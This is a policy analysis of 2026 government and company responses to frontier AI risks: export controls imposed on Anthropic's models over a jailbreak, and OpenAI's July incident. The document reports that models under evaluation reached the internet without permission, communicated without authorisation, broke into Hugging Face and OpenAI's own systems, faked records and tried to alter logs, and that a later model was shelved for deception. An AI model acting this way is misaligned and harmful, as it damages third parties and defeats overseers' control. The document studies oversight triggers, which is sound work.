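Lutnick relied on two legal provisions. One lets the Commerce Department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The other, from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that applying these provisions to every foreign person worldwide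 was unprecedented.

It is also doubtful that Anthropic exports anything when a foreigner uses its model. The user sends a question and receives an answer, while the model's weights stay on computers that Anthropic controls. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department said that remote use of cloud software was not an export. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests the bill's supporters thought the department lacked that power.

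Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the possible reply that access might amount to a slow transfer of the technology, because a foreign company could train its own model on a huge number of another model's answers, a process known as distillation. But export rules do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States the compiled version of a program as an export, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The essay calls the order's legal basis "novel and uncertain".

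The order disrupted Anthropic's customers but ended before any court ruled on it. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The government could therefore use the same legal theory again, and the next company would have no precedent to rely on.

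Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but argued that such a power needs a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A company under an order has an incentive to ask for more procedure, but members of Congress had similar concerns. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans asked Lutnick what evidence and standards the department had used, who could restore access and what would persuade them to do so. Two of the four, Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte, sponsored the House shutdown bills a month later.

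#### How access returned

The talks had reached an impasse by 16 June. Ten days later, Lutnick allowed organisations on an approved list to use Mythos 5 without a licence. The letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), cited "significant progress" and Anthropic's promise to work with the government on standards and releases. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable the next day.

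By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked more harmless coding requests. Beyond fixing the jailbreak, the company promised the government early access to future models, staff to help test them and computing power for research. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it remained unclear which changes had satisfied the department, particularly on access by foreign nationals.

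The order had no published exit condition, so Anthropic had to negotiate one while its best models were offline, which gave officials a great deal of bargaining power. Lutnick also reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments.

Other companies noticed, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 first to a small group of approved customers at the government's request. When a member of Congress asked how officials could get the next developer to come forward voluntarily, Kessler said companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal". The executive order's voluntary scheme had become harder to refuse, although its text had not changed.

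#### What a defined trigger would have changed

A trigger would first have needed a threshold for how serious a jailbreak must be. Anthropic admitted that governments had no agreed standard for when to act, and it began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores a jailbreak on four points: how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it takes to use, and how easily others can find it. Amazon's jailbreak would score low on added ability, because weaker models could do the same things, but might score higher on ease of use.

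A law could make a high score the trigger and have a government laboratory do the scoring. It should not adopt the companies' own scale, because the companies would then decide when the government could stop them. Mayer Brown suggests that the Commerce Department could instead use an existing category of export control to publish the technical thresholds that concern it.

With such a standard, officials and Anthropic would probably still have disagreed on 12 June, but they could have tested the point in dispute. A rule on scope would also have helped, because officials could have ordered Anthropic to block only the disputed hacking tasks, leaving hundreds of millions of people with access to everything else. Under the 72-hour limit that ARI proposed in August, the government would have had to defend the order in court by the evening of Monday 15 June.

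A strict trigger might also have prevented a justified order. If officials had secret evidence of Chinese access to Mythos, they could not have used it under a rule limited to jailbreaks. A law could add unauthorised access as a separate trigger and let a judge examine the evidence in private.

### The OpenAI incident disclosed in July

Officials could act within a day in June because another company had told them about the problem. In July, OpenAI had most of the evidence but did not understand it in time. The table combines dates from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and other accounts.

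| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | A model reaches the internet without permission | An internal OpenAI team saw some such cases in late May |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags suspicious activity | OpenAI's on-call staff, who let the evaluation continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident, then resumes testing | Its security team, which missed the wider significance |
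| 11–13 July | Models break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which detects and stops the intrusion |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack | The public and law enforcement, but not who was responsible |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to connect its tests with the attack | OpenAI, then Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | Everyone |

It is harder to establish when the government knew. Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement by 16 July, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*, citing Reuters, reports that Hugging Face contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised its models were responsible. OpenAI said the Reuters report contained inaccuracies but did not identify them.

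Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026) shows that the White House had received a briefing by 23 July. Representative Greg Casar asked OpenAI whether it had informed any agency, and he says its reply on 31 August named none (Casar, 2026). Federal officials may therefore have learned who was responsible from the public announcement on 21 July, eight weeks after the first unauthorised connection.

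#### Missed chances to stop

The alert on 27 June was the best opportunity to intervene. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that staff traced it to AI agents communicating without authorisation, but decided not to stop the evaluation. The models entered Hugging Face two weeks later. OpenAI later acknowledged that some early signals could have led to a faster response. The 30-minute rule it adopted in August would have required halting the test, because the activity behind the alert was real.

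Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July was another opportunity to act. Its chief executive said the company had suspected that the attacker came from a leading AI laboratory. A dormant body could have asked every frontier developer that day to search its logs, and might have identified OpenAI up to four days sooner. That would have been too late for Hugging Face, but OpenAI's models were still active, and on 19 July they gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research systems.

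This suggests that an oversight body should accept reports from victims as well as developers. A victim has a strong reason to report an attack, and in this case the victim alerted the authorities first.

#### Which triggers the incident would have met

| Trigger | Would the incident have met it? |
|---|---|
| Invented panel: unauthorised operation on outside computers | Yes, by 9 July |
| Invented panel's numerical version: more than 100 outside machines | Apparently not |
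| AI Kill Switch Act | Arguable |
| FRONTIER Act emergency order | Doubtful |
| California's reporting law, SB 53 | No |
| OpenAI's own capability thresholds | OpenAI had not told Casar how it had classified the models |

On 9 July the models entered an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs. If anyone had known, this would have met the invented panel's judgement trigger two days before the intrusion into Hugging Face. The numerical trigger would probably have missed the incident, because the models ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers, well below the threshold of 100. A low enough threshold would have caught this case, but nobody would have known beforehand which number to choose.

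Under the Kill Switch Act, the government could point out that the models had tried to hide their actions. Casar's letter says investigators found agents faking records and trying to alter logs. OpenAI could rely on the bill's exclusion for testing and its gap for internal models, but that gap would not apply to GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model that also took part.

The known harm was far below the FRONTIER Act's thresholds, although a secretary could have argued that models able to do this might soon cause much greater harm.

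California's law is the only one in the table that was in force. A state official told a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. If it had, OpenAI would have had to report it within 15 days of discovering it, under the text that Counsel Stack reproduces. The deadline would have been 12 July, during the attack, if discovery meant the alert on 27 June, or 4 August if it meant 20 July, when OpenAI understood what had happened. A law could avoid this ambiguity by counting the days from the first alert.

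#### The response

OpenAI itself deactivated the internal model, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access, according to updates to its original announcement (OpenAI, 2026). It also delayed the release of Astra. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company in August, and other states asked it to preserve documents. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the company later asked California to strengthen its AI law.

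METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated independently, but Casar objected that they had only six days of supervised access and could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July. Those dates excluded the first signs in May and the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. A dormant body investigating after activation would need to choose which dates to examine, because the period before the first alert shows how long the developer failed to notice a problem.

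### Company thresholds in 2026

Companies' own thresholds led to opposite results during the year. In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, which no condition had yet triggered, whereas OpenAI paused some internal work on Astra in August, as Fortune (2026) reported.

In September OpenAI shelved the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests because it was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026).

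OpenAI's decision is evidence that a company can hold back a valuable product without an outside order. One explanation for the difference is how much each company stood to lose. Shelving one version delayed OpenAI by weeks, while Anthropic's old pledge could have stopped its training indefinitely as its rivals continued. Another is that OpenAI was under investigation for the July incident and had more reason than usual to be careful. Telling these explanations apart would take a case in which a company with no recent scandal faced a long and expensive pause.
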